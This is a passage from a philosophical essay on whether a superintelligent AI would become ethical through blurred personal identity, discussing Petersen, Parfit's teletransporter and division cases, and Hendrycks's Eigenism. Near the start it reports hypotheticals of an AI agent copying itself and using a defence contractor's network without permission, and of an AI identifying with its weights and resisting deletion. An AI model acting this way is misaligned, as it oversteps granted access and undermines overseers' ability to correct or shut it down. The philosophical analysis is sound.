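Chalmers's threads consist of memories and Bostrom's of goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) come closer to Bostrom because they want to know whom the law should punish. They imagine an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a household's internet connection, recruits other companies' models to help, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Punishing one of these programs will deter the others only if they care what happens to it.

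Arbel and colleagues explain this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty commits a crime and doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will have no effect on Betty. But suppose both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Then Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and go to prison while Betty carries on. To deter them, the law has to treat them as one agent.

This supports Petersen's claim that bodies and memories don't divide software neatly into individuals. But if we count agents by their goals, the important boundary is between those who have a given goal and those who don't. Anna and Betty can be one agent because they want the same outcomes. A paperclip maximiser and its thousand copies are one agent for the same reason, but the people it would turn into paperclips are not part of that agent, because they don't share its goal.

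The 2026 paper *The Artificial Self* describes several other boundaries that an AI could consistently draw around itself, but these don't include humans either. The widest includes only other AIs with shared values. An AI that identified with its weights, the numbers learned in training, might try to stop anyone deleting them. One that identified with a whole family of models might accept its replacement as a normal stage of life. A group of instances that saw itself as a single intelligence might sacrifice some of its members. The paper reports that telling an AI which boundary to adopt can alter its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

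A shared identity also doesn't settle whose welfare is at stake. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems could have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. If a thousand copies can suffer, each may deserve moral concern, even though the law would have only one agent to deter.

### From later selves to descendants

Petersen uses "successor" for a later self or descendant on the same teleological thread, and "predecessor" for an earlier self or ancestor. His argument extends the agent's concern from one of these to another.

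Petersen's argument starts with a paperclip maximiser that could either spend a year improving itself or build a better successor with the same goal and switch itself off. If both options produce the same number of clips, the machine has no reason to prefer making them itself. Petersen infers that, for such a machine, there is no real difference between a future self achieving its goals and a separate descendant doing so.

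This seems right for paperclips, but some goals are different. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro won't be satisfied when a friend climbs it. Arbel and colleagues call these goals indexical, because they are achieved only if the agent who has them achieves them. An AI might want to help a user *itself*, not merely want the user to get help. For that AI, it would matter a great deal whether a descendant counted as the same agent.

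A machine built to make paperclips has only a limited kind of concern for its later selves. It wants them to exist and work well because they will make clips. When one wears out, the machine will melt it down for wire, and it would do the same to its present self. Other agents would therefore gain little protection if the machine saw them as no different from its later selves.

### From descendants to designers

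The machine designs its successors to pursue its own goals, so Petersen thinks it must see that its predecessors designed it to pursue theirs. Those predecessors include its human designers, and it doesn't matter that they are biological. This premise is Petersen's own, unlike those borrowed from Bostrom.

The two directions are less alike than they look. Suppose a machine wants as many clips as possible, useful or not, while its designers wanted only useful ones. It is about to build a successor, and it expects the following results:

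| Successor's goal | Clips of any kind |
|---|---|
| As many clips as possible | 100 million |
| Only useful clips | 40 million |

By its own standard, the machine gains 60 million clips if it passes on its goal. Now suppose it considers adopting its designers' goal itself. It can expect about 40 million clips if it does and 100 million if it doesn't, so the reason it had for passing on its goal is also a reason for refusing theirs. The designers would prefer the machine to share their goal, which gives them a reason to build it differently but gives the machine no reason to change.

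Petersen can reply that this machine has already settled on a goal, whereas the argument is about a machine still working out what its goal is. For such a machine, the designers' intentions could be very good evidence. This is the most plausible form of the backward step, but whether it works depends on what the machine is trying to find out. If the designers built it to discover and do what they meant, their intentions determine its goal. If they built it to find whatever goal best explains its reward signals, their intentions are only evidence, and another goal may explain the signals better. Petersen writes that learning the predecessors' goals is "at least highly relevant to" learning one's own, and maybe the same thing. The relevance is easy to grant, but the argument needs something closer to the claim that they are the same.

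People are a useful test because we also know a lot about where our goals came from. People who use contraception can understand evolution well without deciding that their real goal is to spread their genes.

An example with parents avoids the objection that evolution has no intentions and so never aimed us at anything. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want someone to take over the farm. She grows up, learns exactly why they had her, and becomes a dentist. She may owe her parents something, and perhaps she should have thought harder about the farm, but she hasn't made a mistake about what she wants.

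The blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* draws a more hopeful lesson from evolution. It argues that although evolution built us to breed, our general ability to reason let us work out that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational, so a generally intelligent AI might make moral discoveries too. If this is right, it supports the idea that intelligent agents become ethical. But it doesn't support the backward step, because on this account people discovered something about ethics by reasoning beyond what evolution had built them to do, not by adopting evolution's goals.

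### The mad scientist

Learning what the designers wanted helps only if they wanted something decent. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who builds the paperclip maximiser as revenge on her first boss, who ran an office supply shop. She really wants to turn everything and everyone into paperclips, so if the machine adopts her goal, the result is just as bad as before.

Petersen replies that the mad scientist also got her goals from predecessors, and that the machine will see no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It will therefore look beyond her plan for revenge to the wider set of human goals to which hers belong.

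This could help if the mad scientist is confused. She may believe she wants everyone dead when she really wants an apology. A machine that understood her history might work this out, and it would serve her better by getting the apology. But she may not be confused. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's suggestion that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who wanted as much suffering as possible and had no conflicting goals. If somebody like that built the machine, looking more closely at their goals would only make matters worse.

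Tracing an agent's goals further back doesn't remove the difficulty. The mad scientist's grandmother may have wanted her to be kind, and this may help explain how she turned out, but it doesn't mean that she now wants to be kind. Two brothers can have the same parents and upbringing, yet one can become a doctor and the other a poisoner. Their goals have a common origin, but that doesn't make the doctor's goals part of what the poisoner wants.

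The word "thread" makes this difference hard to see. In Bostrom's sense, a shared goal holds a teleological thread together. The grandmother would have been appalled by the goal of revenge, so she isn't on that thread. In a looser sense, a thread is any chain of people who influenced one another's goals, and she is on it. But threads mattered because agents on the same thread will carry on one another's projects, and that needn't be true in the looser sense.

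There is also no obvious place to stop. The machine could go back through the grandmother's ancestors to the first humans, then to other animals, and eventually to bacteria. At some point in that sequence, the creatures no longer have intentions. If the machine should stop at human beings, or at creatures that can want things, it needs a reason other than having come from them, because it came from all the others too.

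### From people to every creature

The argument needs another step to reach everyone's goals. The machine's designers are its predecessors, but a chicken is connected to it only through an ancestor that the chicken shares with the designers. A reason to respect one's predecessors isn't obviously a reason to respect all of their other descendants.

Petersen's argument rests on more than ancestry. While the machine is still learning its goal, there is no settled fact about which thread it is on, and its designers may be unsure about their goals too. There are "just a lot of goals", and the machine has to find the best overall fit among them. Many of these goals conflict, but Petersen thinks the machine can handle these conflicts the same way it already has to handle conflicts among its own goals.

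Petersen argues that reasoning like this over the goals of all creatures, in order to decide on one's own, is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning. He compares it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He also suggests that followers of Kant and the utilitarian John Stuart Mill could agree on it, since both traditions ask us to reason impartially over our own goals and other people's.

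A machine that did reason in this way would probably be much safer than the original paperclip maximiser, but we need a reason to expect that it would. If there are no settled facts about which goals are its own, it doesn't follow that all of them are, just as a dispute over a fence doesn't make both gardens common land. How much a blurred boundary matters is still a large question. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this problem because the designers would tell the machine to consult humanity, so it wouldn't have to discover that it should.

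The conflicts also raise the problem of how much weight the machine should give each goal. If it gets one reward for the sight of clips and another for the sound of them, its designers have decided how strong each reward is, but nobody has decided how much weight it should give to what a frog wants.

Imagine that the machine has to choose what to do with a valley. Its designer wants a paperclip factory there, 12 villagers want to keep their village, and 400 frogs would do best if the whole valley became a marsh. The machine adds up the weights of the goals that each choice would satisfy:

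| Weight of each goal | Factory | Village | Marsh | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person 1, each frog 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 | Village |
| Designer 20, each villager 1, each frog 0 | 20 | 12 | 0 | Factory |
| Every creature 1 | 1 | 12 | 400 | Marsh |

The machine reasons equally well in all three cases. It understands what everyone wants, takes the conflicts seriously and finds the best fit. Which creatures get their way depends on the weights, and coherence doesn't determine the weights. Giving the designer a weight of 20 might even look natural to a machine that had followed the argument this far, because the designer is a much closer predecessor than the villagers.

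We could tell the machine to count everyone equally. Most people who care about ethics would agree that this is better than favouring whoever built it, although many would hesitate to sacrifice the village for the frogs. But then we would have put impartiality into the machine's reasoning ourselves, when the argument was supposed to show that the machine would arrive at it on its own.

### How likely is the whole argument?

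Petersen gives the conclusion about a 30% chance of being true. That is lower than Petersen would have said before reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but probably a good deal higher than Bostrom would say. Petersen thinks even a 30% chance that a highly intelligent AI would become ethical on its own should affect how much we spend on AI safety, because that money could otherwise save people from starving today. But Petersen also admits that leaving the opposing view with a 70% chance is "hardly a triumph", and recommends being very cautious.

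Six independent steps with an 82% chance each would give the same figure, but the steps are probably not independent. Learning that one is true should often change how likely we think another is.

Steps 1 and 2, for instance, support each other. If a superintelligence has to learn its final goal, it is more likely to do so by reasoning. If all six steps were always true or false together, the chance that the whole argument is right would be 82%.

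Other steps make each other less likely. According to step 3, the agent keeps its goals consistent over time, and one way to do that is to guard them fiercely. An agent that does this is less likely to adopt everyone else's goals, which step 5 requires. In the worst case, the steps would fail together as rarely as possible. Each has an 18% chance of being false, and six times 18% is more than 100%, so at least one step could always be false. The chance that all six are true would then be zero, even though each is quite likely on its own.

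So an 82% chance for each step is compatible with any total from zero to 82%. A more informative estimate would give each step's chance assuming the earlier steps are true. Step 5 moves back to the designers and out to everyone else, and both moves are weaker than anything Petersen takes from Bostrom. If step 5 has a 40% chance of being true given the first four, the remaining steps must average about 94% for the total to reach 30%. If that chance is below 30%, the total can't reach 30% even if every other step is certain.

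## Parfit: personal identity and the case against self-interest

The idea that people are less separate than they seem owes a lot to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit argues that most of us have false beliefs about what we are, and that correcting them should change our views about what we have reason to do. He also makes an argument against self-interest that doesn't depend on any theory of what people are, so someone could accept one argument and reject the other.

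### The teletransporter

Parfit imagines entering a cubicle on Earth and pressing a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. It beams the record to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy of him out of new matter. The man who steps out on Mars remembers pressing the button and even has the cut on his lip from shaving that morning.

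Parfit may have travelled to Mars, or he may have died and left a replica behind. The second view becomes more tempting when a newer scanner leaves the original man alive but damages his heart, so that he has only a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. They seem to be two people, since if one pinches himself, the other feels nothing.

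Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing, as two white billiard balls are. And if someone paints one of the balls red, it looks different but is still the same ball. A nervous traveller already knows that the man on Mars will be exactly like him, and wants to know whether that man will *be* him.

A reductionist thinks that once we know what happens to a person's body, brain and mental life, there may be nothing left to find out. Parfit compares people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and a few years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club? If the old rules don't cover this situation, there may be no answer, even though we know everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question empty. We can decide to call it the same club, but we would only be choosing a description.

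Most people think they are different from clubs. They feel that anyone who wakes up on Mars must be either Parfit or somebody else, even if nobody could ever tell which. According to Parfit, this could be true only if a person were something, such as a soul, separate from a brain, a body and a series of experiences.

### Turning into Greta Garbo

Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a range of operations that surgeons might perform on him. In the first, they do nothing. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Greta Garbo as she was at 30. The operations in between replace a growing share of his cells with cells like hers. After an early one, he would have a few apparent memories of her life and would enjoy acting, which he doesn't now. After a late one, the person who woke up would be just like Garbo except for a few of Parfit's memories and habits.

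The patient clearly survives the first operation and clearly doesn't survive the last. If there is always a yes-or-no answer in between, there must be two neighbouring operations that differ by only a few cells and one small trait, yet the patient survives one and not the other. Nobody could find out which two they are. Even the person who wakes up couldn't settle it, because someone with a mixture of two people's memories is no authority on who they are. Parfit finds it easier to believe that, for operations in the middle, the question of whether the patient survives is empty.

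What we know about brains suggests that replacing someone's brain bit by bit would change the person gradually. Parfit allows that the evidence could have shown otherwise. If people had souls that carried their memories and character, surgeons might replace more and more of someone's brain without changing the person, until replacing a few more cells produced somebody completely different.

If we drew a line anyway, say at half the cells, it would be irrational to regard one operation as survival and the next as death when the only important difference between them was the line we had drawn.

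This is good support for Petersen's claim that the boundary between agents isn't sharp. It is weaker support for the idea that the boundary is unimportant, since Parfit and Garbo are still plainly two people.

### Dividing one person into two

Parfit uses a different case to show that identity is not what matters. He imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body is dying, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each remembers Parfit's life, has his character and believes he is Parfit.

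Parts of this case have happened. Some people have survived with one hemisphere of their brain disabled by a stroke or injury. Surgeons have also disconnected patients' hemispheres, which produced two separate streams of consciousness in one head. Probably no one will ever divide the lower brain without damaging it, but Parfit thinks an impossible case can still help us find out what we care about.

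His argument goes like this:

1. Parfit would survive if the surgeons moved his whole brain into one brother's body.
2. People can survive with only one working hemisphere.
3. So he would survive if the surgeons moved half of his brain and destroyed the other half.
4. When both halves survive, his relation to each of the two people is just like his relation to the single survivor in step 3.
5. So his relation to each of them includes everything he needs in order to survive.
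6. But he can't be both of them, because they are two different people, and nothing could make him one of them and not the other. The best description is that he is neither.
7. So he can lose his identity without losing what matters in survival.

Someone might object to step 6 by saying that there is still one person, now with two bodies. Parfit replies that the two could live on opposite sides of the world, change in different ways, and one day play tennis without recognising each other. It would be very odd to say that this was one person playing against himself.

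Parfit disagrees with anyone who accepts step 6 and concludes that division is as bad as death. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asks. He compares such a person to a patient who hears that a drug will double his remaining years and thinks that taking it would kill him. In division, the extra years are simply lived at the same time as the others. Division would have some drawbacks, since both people would want to write the same book and live with the same woman, but it could suit someone who had always wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher.

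### The relation that matters

If identity isn't what matters, something else has to explain why it makes sense to want to be alive next year. Parfit's answer is relation R, which he defines using two simpler relations.

Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a mind at one time and a mind at another. Someone has such links with last summer if they remember swimming in the sea, carry out a plan they made there, or still have the beliefs and habits they had then. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Relation R is connectedness, continuity or both. Parfit thinks it can have any cause, including a radio signal to Mars.

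A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing about being six and have none of the same desires. She is barely connected to the girl she was, but she is continuous with her, because each day of her life has strong links to the next. Parfit thinks both relations matter. If only continuity mattered, he would have no reason to mind losing all his memories of his past life, or ceasing to love everyone he now loves, as long as each day still had strong links to the next.

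He sums up the difference between identity and R in a formula:

PI = R + U

PI is personal identity, and U, for uniqueness, means that R holds between one person now and only one person later. Division removes U but leaves R, so the argument depends on U having little value. Parfit tests this by imagining that the scanner sends his record both to Mars and to Io, one of Jupiter's moons. As long as only the machine on Mars makes a copy, the man there is Parfit according to the formula. If scientists on Io then make another copy, the man on Mars stops being Parfit, although nothing has changed on Mars. Parfit finds it hard to believe that so much could depend on whether someone makes a copy on Io, and concludes that most of the value of survival comes from R.

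Parfit found this conclusion liberating. His life had felt like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared. Other people seemed closer, and he became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about theirs.

This is very like the change Petersen hopes for in a superintelligence. But Parfit is only reporting how the theory affected him, and he says it may affect others differently. He also expected that he would always feel some fear in the teletransporter, much as he felt afraid looking down from a skyscraper while knowing he was safe.

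### An attack from two sides

Parfit calls egoism, taken as a theory of rationality, the self-interest theory. In his simplest objection to it, someone chooses a painful death to save several other people, knowing that if they refused they would feel no remorse and go on to have a good life. The theory implies that their choice is irrational, but, as Chappell argues in *Parfit's Ethics* (2021), it is hard to find any fair basis for this verdict.

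Parfit also has a more theoretical objection. Because egoism is neutral between times but partial between people, it is in an awkward position between two rivals:

| | An agent's own later interests | Other people's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory (simplest version) | Count only if the agent cares about them now | Count only if the agent cares about them now |
| Self-interest theory | Count as much as present ones | Count only as a means to the agent's own good |
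| Impartial morality | Count equally | Count equally |

Suppose a woman can avoid a week of toothache in ten years' time by spending an unpleasant afternoon at the dentist now. The egoist says she should go, because the toothache will hurt just as much then as it would now. But a stranger's toothache would hurt just as much too, so by the same reasoning she should give up an afternoon to spare a stranger. If the egoist objects that the stranger is someone else, a present-aim theorist can object that ten years from now is some other time. As Chappell explains, Parfit thinks "I" and "now" are alike in this respect, and that a theory should treat both as important or neither.

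Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, agrees that egoism is false but isn't persuaded by this argument. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for the difference. Adams doesn't see why an egoist should then have to argue that other people are different from other times, if the egoist finds this obvious. Adams puts more trust in the intuition that it can be rational to care about some things more than about oneself.

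Even if the two-sided attack works, an egoist need not respond by becoming ethical. An agent could escape the attack by becoming impartial, but also by caring about its own future only when it happened to want to. Parfit rejects the simplest present-aim theory, under which an agent may pursue whatever it now wants. He prefers a critical version, under which some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required, but he deliberately leaves open whether concern for other people's needs is one of the required ones. So he concludes that it can be rational to act against one's own interests, which is a much weaker claim than that selfishness is irrational.

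### Is one's own future special?

Sidgwick thought that the distinction between individuals is fundamental, and that each of us is therefore concerned with the quality of our own existence in a way that we aren't concerned with anyone else's. He couldn't see how anyone could prove that this distinction shouldn't also be fundamental in deciding what to aim at.

Parfit points out that Sidgwick also saw a way to undermine this. Hume had described the self as only a series of feelings. If that is right, Sidgwick asked, why should one part of the series care more about another part of the same series than about any other series?

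The extreme claim is that, if reductionism is true, nobody has a special reason to care about their own future. The philosopher John Perry accepts something like this. On his view, if he learns that someone will be in pain tomorrow, he has some reason to prevent it, whoever that person is. Learning that he will be the one in pain gives him no further reason, unless the pain would interfere with his present projects.

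According to the moderate claim, relation R gives people a special reason to care about their own futures. A defender might point out that parents have special reasons to care about their children, even though their children are different people. But a defender of the extreme claim can ask why parents should care specially about their children's futures, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. The fact that nearly everyone cares about their own future doesn't support the moderate claim, because evolution would have given us this concern whether or not we had a reason for it. Parfit thinks both claims are defensible, and he knows of no argument that refutes either.

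The moderate claim suggests that concern can come in degrees. Connectedness is one of the two things that give us reason to care about our futures, and it usually weakens over the years. Suppose Parfit expects a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. He has far more psychological links with himself tomorrow than with himself in forty years, so he thinks it can't be irrational to care less about the later pain. He may let his concern weaken as connectedness does, but he doesn't have to.

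This contradicts the self-interest theory, which requires equal concern for every part of one's future. An egoist might reply that every part of his future is equally his. Parfit agrees, but thinks this is trivial. He compares it to the fact that the birds outside his window are his relatives, since they share an ancestor with him. In one sense they are as much his relatives as his children would be, but it doesn't follow that they should get an equal share of his money.

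Adams notes that Parfit simply asserts that weaker connections may reduce concern and that nobody can defensibly deny this. Adams thinks common sense would give us as much reason to care about next week as about tomorrow, but doesn't insist that caring less about a more distant future would be irrational.

### Smoking now and suffering later

If it can be rational to care less about the distant future, some very imprudent behaviour can be rational too. For example, a boy might start smoking for small pleasures, knowing it may give him a painful early death. Parfit thinks we can no longer call all such choices irrational, although this boy's choice might be irrational if he cared far too little about his future.

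Parfit still wants to criticise the boy, so he turns to morality. The boy's attitude to his later self is rather like his attitude to his friends' elderly parents, and it would be wrong to impose the risk of such a death on them. Parfit concludes that great imprudence is morally wrong. He suggests we could object to it because it increases total suffering, or because people have special obligations to their future selves, as they do to their children.

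Arguments for convergence usually start with an agent that cares about its own future and try to extend that concern to other people. Parfit instead gives up part of the case for prudence, then uses a moral rule against harming others to protect the later self. An agent that had no such rule and didn't mind harming other people wouldn't mind harming its later self either.

An earlier self may also want protection from a later one. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she might reasonably refuse, out of loyalty to the young man she married.

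Adams reverses the story so that the young couple are arch-conservatives and the wife promises never to let her husband give the land away. Later they both become liberals. Adams thinks that she is now free to sign, and that our reaction to the original story depends on our sympathy for the husband's socialist ideals. If so, how much an agent owes to its earlier self's goals depends partly on whether those goals are good, and the agent would already need some ethics to judge that.

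### Who gets compensated?

Sidgwick's distinction also supports an objection to adding everyone's interests together. If a woman has a painful operation so that she can walk comfortably later, her own comfort compensates her for the pain, but nothing compensates her if she goes through the same pain to help a stranger walk. The political philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

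Parfit accepts that a benefit to a stranger doesn't compensate the person who bears the burden. But he argues that the benefit can still outweigh the burden, so it could be right to help the stranger if the benefit is large enough. This part of his reply doesn't depend on reductionism about personal identity.

Reductionists add that compensation requires the person who bears a burden to be the same person who receives the benefit. If the fact that they are the same person is less deep than we thought, it may also matter less morally. We might then see the boundaries between lives as more like borders between countries than the edges of squares on a chessboard.

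Parfit tests this with a child who could go through some hardship, either for the sake of her own adult life or to give a similar benefit to her younger brother. Most people think the hardship may be fair if she benefits later, but is unfair if her brother benefits. A reductionist has some reason to treat the two cases alike, but could do so in opposite ways. They could say, as a utilitarian would, that it doesn't matter who gets the benefit, or they could say that even the first case is unfair, because the child has such weak links to the adult she will become.

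Parfit thinks his theory gives some support to both responses. He concludes only that ignoring how benefits and burdens fall on different people is more plausible than it would be if people were separate entities like souls. He still finds it implausible to give fair distribution no weight, and he doesn't claim to have shown that utilitarianism is true.

Parfit also considers the more radical view that a benefit at one time can never compensate for a burden at another, even within one life. Fairness would then apply to people's experiences at each moment, and we should give priority to relieving the worst experiences. In *Reasons and Persons* he calls this view defensible but not compulsory. By 1986, Adams reports, he doubted that anyone could defensibly claim that compensation over time is possible.

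Adams thinks this goes too far. Most people believe that a nation can receive compensation for past wrongs, although hardly anyone thinks a nation is something separate from its citizens and territory. Parfit himself holds that having a future person with relation R to him is about as good for him as ordinary survival. If so, Adams argues, benefits to that person should be able to compensate Parfit too.

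### Caring about whole lives

Parfit convinced the philosopher Susan Wolf that reductionism is true, but Adams quotes her as writing that this "does not lessen the degree of my interest in persons a bit". Wolf thinks we care about people because they can live interesting, admirable and rewarding lives. An experience can't live a life, so it would be strange to start caring more about experiences and less about the people who have them.

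Wolf also thinks that matching our concern to the degree of psychological connectedness would be bad for children. A toddler has few psychological links to the adult she will become. Parents who loved the toddler but hardly cared about the adult would have little reason to make the child do anything unpleasant for the sake of her development.

Parfit replied that the good effects of a desire give us a reason to have it but don't make the desire rational. Even if indifference to future Tuesdays had excellent effects, it would still be irrational.

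Adams thinks there is more to Wolf's objection than this. Someone who treats their whole life as a project can get married, take out a thirty-year mortgage or begin research that will take twenty years. Much of what people value depends on projects like these. People didn't infer their concern for their future from a belief in souls, so they needn't give it up when they lose that belief. This is close to Korsgaard's view that the reasons for treating a future self as one's own are practical.

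Adams adds that what it is reasonable to care about in our world may differ from what would be reasonable if people regularly divided. This is a good defence of ordinary human self-concern, but it may not cover software. Adams accepts that if people often split and merged, it might no longer make sense for them to think of pasts and futures as their own in the way we do. Programs can already copy themselves, so Parfit's conclusions may fit them better than they fit us.

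Mark Johnston raised a more basic objection in the 1990s. Parfit had argued that if identity just consists in relation R holding uniquely, then R must be what matters. Johnston replied that if everything consists in arrangements of particles, and nobody cares about particles for their own sake, similar reasoning would show that nothing matters. It makes more sense, he argued, to say that the particles matter because of what they make up, and R might likewise matter because it usually makes up the life of a single person. Johnston agreed that it would be reasonable to care about both people after a division, but he saw this as an exception that leaves ordinary self-concern intact.

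Parfit answered that his reasoning applies only when two descriptions report the same fact, as with the club that starts meeting again. A description of pain and a description of particles don't report the same fact, even if particles are all there is. This answers the worry that nothing would matter. But it doesn't rule out treating division as an exception, so someone can accept everything Parfit says about the triplets and still care about their own survival in the usual way.

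### What an egoist would have left

If a selfish machine accepts Parfit's theory of identity, Sidgwick's distinction no longer gives it a deep reason to favour itself. What it should do instead depends on which of Parfit's further claims it accepts.

If the machine accepts the moderate claim, it has special reason to care about anything that has relation R to it. This includes its copies and any later version with enough of its memories and plans, but not a villager whose memories and plans are unrelated to its own.

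If the agent accepts the extreme claim, it has no more reason to prevent its own pain next year than to prevent the villager's, but it might have no reason to prevent either. Perry thinks everyone has some reason to prevent a stranger's pain, so he still has that reason when he gives up his special concern for himself. An egoist has no such reason to begin with, and it doesn't gain one by giving up its special concern for itself.

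Parfit did think there were reasons of this kind. Chappell explains that Parfit came to believe some things matter objectively, so everyone has reason to care about them whatever they want. If the villager's suffering is one of those things, the machine has a reason to help. But that claim about suffering could be just as true if everyone had a soul.

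## How far concern spreads when the boundary is blurred or absent

The boundary between agents may be vague, like the boundary between day and night. Nobody can name the second at which day becomes night, but noon is still day and midnight is still night. If a copy of a machine has spent ten years running a different factory, it may be neither clearly the same agent as the original nor clearly a different one, but a fisherman on another continent is clearly a different agent from either machine.

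So an agent can accept that no sharp line divides its later selves from other agents, and still think that most other agents are well outside the blurred area. Someone might try to reach a stronger conclusion by small steps. Imagine 101 beings in a row, with the machine at one end and the fisherman at the other, each only slightly less like the machine than the one before. It would be arbitrary for the machine to care fully about one being and not at all about its neighbour. But if it has to treat each being the same as its neighbour, it has to treat the fisherman as it treats itself.

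The machine could also avoid arbitrary jumps by letting its concern fade gradually. It could give its own interests a weight of 100, the next being's interests 99, and so on down to the fisherman's, which would get 0 and so not count at all.

A blurred boundary doesn't determine how far an agent's concern should reach. An egoist that gives up the sharp line might care only about the present moment, care about others to varying degrees, or care about everyone equally. It needs a further reason to choose any of these.

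### Caring only about the present

The line between an agent now and the same agent next year is also blurred, so an egoist can treat its own future and the fisherman's alike by caring about neither, as in Parfit's extreme claim.

Concern for one's own future may also be less natural than it seems. In *The Reality of Altruism*, Siderits (2000) observes that a small child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" doesn't at first care about the person who will be sorry. Parents have to teach the child to anticipate future pleasure and pain. Siderits thinks people can learn to identify with strangers in a similar way. But an agent that can learn to care about its future might also be able to stop caring about it.

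An agent that cared literally only about the present moment would have almost nothing to do. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014) explain, while setting out a Buddhist argument in *The Śāntideva Passage*, that nobody can relieve the suffering of their present self, because it is already happening. Someone who takes an aspirin is helping the person they will be in twenty minutes. An agent that cared only about now would therefore not take the aspirin or pull a stranger out of a pond.

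A machine that didn't care about later results would probably be less dangerous than a paperclip maximiser, because it would have no reason to carry out long plans. It would also be useless, so its designers would want to replace it with one that did care. Thinking about selves wouldn't make a paperclip maximiser stop caring about later results, because its goal isn't about itself.

### Caring by degrees

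Under Parfit's moderate claim, an agent may care less about its distant future as its psychological connections with that future weaken. The same reasoning can apply between people. A man who will develop severe dementia may have fewer psychological connections with himself at ninety than with his wife of thirty years.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns this idea into a general theory for humans and AIs. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks an agent's concern for another being should depend on how much of the agent's identity that being carries. An agent with the identity pattern *u* ranks outcomes by this total:

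S<sub>u</sub> = sum over all beings *i* of [ c<sub>u</sub>(*i*) × w(*i*) ]

Here w(*i*) is how well being *i* is doing, and c<sub>u</sub>(*i*) is its connectedness to the agent, a number from 0 to 1. The agent multiplies the two for each being and adds up the results. The pattern includes memories, relationships, values and other traits, and the agent normally has more of it than anyone else does.

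Egoism and utilitarianism are limiting cases of this formula. An egoist assigns a connectedness of 1 to itself and 0 to everything else, while a utilitarian assigns 1 to every creature that can feel. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie between these extremes.

We can't find them just by counting what two minds have in common. Millions of AI models know English and basic logic, so each would come out as closely connected to all the others. Hendrycks therefore divides the credit for each piece of information among all the beings that hold it. The method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out how to share the credit for a joint result among the people who contributed to it. If the pieces are independent of one another, the formula is:

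c<sub>u</sub>(*i*) = [ sum over the pieces *X* that *i* shares with *u* of H(*X*) ÷ n(*X*) ] ÷ H(*u*)

H(*X*) is the amount of information in a piece, n(*X*) is the number of beings that hold it, and H(*u*) is the amount of information in the whole pattern.

Suppose an agent's pattern contains 10 bits of information, 6 that it alone holds and 4 that it shares with three other beings. It gets full credit for its private bits and a quarter of the credit for the shared ones, so its weight is (6 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.7. Each of the others gets only a quarter of the credit for the shared bits, so its weight is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1.

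The agent has to choose between 2 units of wellbeing for itself and 10 units for one of the others:

| | Weight on itself | Weight on each other being | Score of 2 units for itself | Score of 10 units for one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Eigenist | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The eigenist agent helps itself. It would instead help the other being if that being could gain more than 14 units, or help all three others if they could gain 10 units each, which would score 3.0.

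Friendship changes the weights. Suppose one of the three others comes to share 2 of the agent's private bits, perhaps because they have worked together for years. The agent's weight falls to 0.6 and the friend's rises to 0.2, while the two strangers stay at 0.1 each. Two units for the agent now score 1.2, so the agent would give them up to bring its friend 10 units, which score 2.0, but not to bring a stranger 10 units, which still score 1.0.

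Real strangers do much worse than this. Hendrycks estimates the weights for a typical human, partly from how much time and private history people share:

| Being | Estimated weight |
|---|---|
| The person themselves | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Colleague | 0.0026 |
| Foreign stranger | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

On these figures, people should count their own wellbeing about 900 billion times as much as a foreign stranger's. All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together have a weight of about 0.005, so gaining one unit of wellbeing for oneself would be better than giving each of them 100.

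Hendrycks describes the estimates as illustrative. He argues that strangers' combined interests still count enough to justify policies that help millions of people at some inconvenience to oneself. Given his numbers, this is hard to believe unless the inconvenience is tiny. He also argues that cruelty to strangers would damage the norms that make cooperation possible. That is a better reason for people to behave well, but a superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

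The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that similarity isn't morally important. If two people are otherwise identical but one shares your favourite colour, the theory gives you slightly more reason to care about that one. It could also tell a parent to save a stranger's child who was more similar to the parent than their own. This would be rare, because Hendrycks's measure gives a lot of weight to private history, but a parent's reason for saving their own child shouldn't depend on similarity.

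The post also argues that Eigenism is still egoism, only with a larger self. According to Hendrycks, self-interest leads us to care for others once we realise how far we extend. If we discovered that each person was a completely separate soul, then by this reasoning we should care only about ourselves. Hendrycks allows that connectedness could measure something other than identity, but then blurred identity would no longer be the reason for caring about others.

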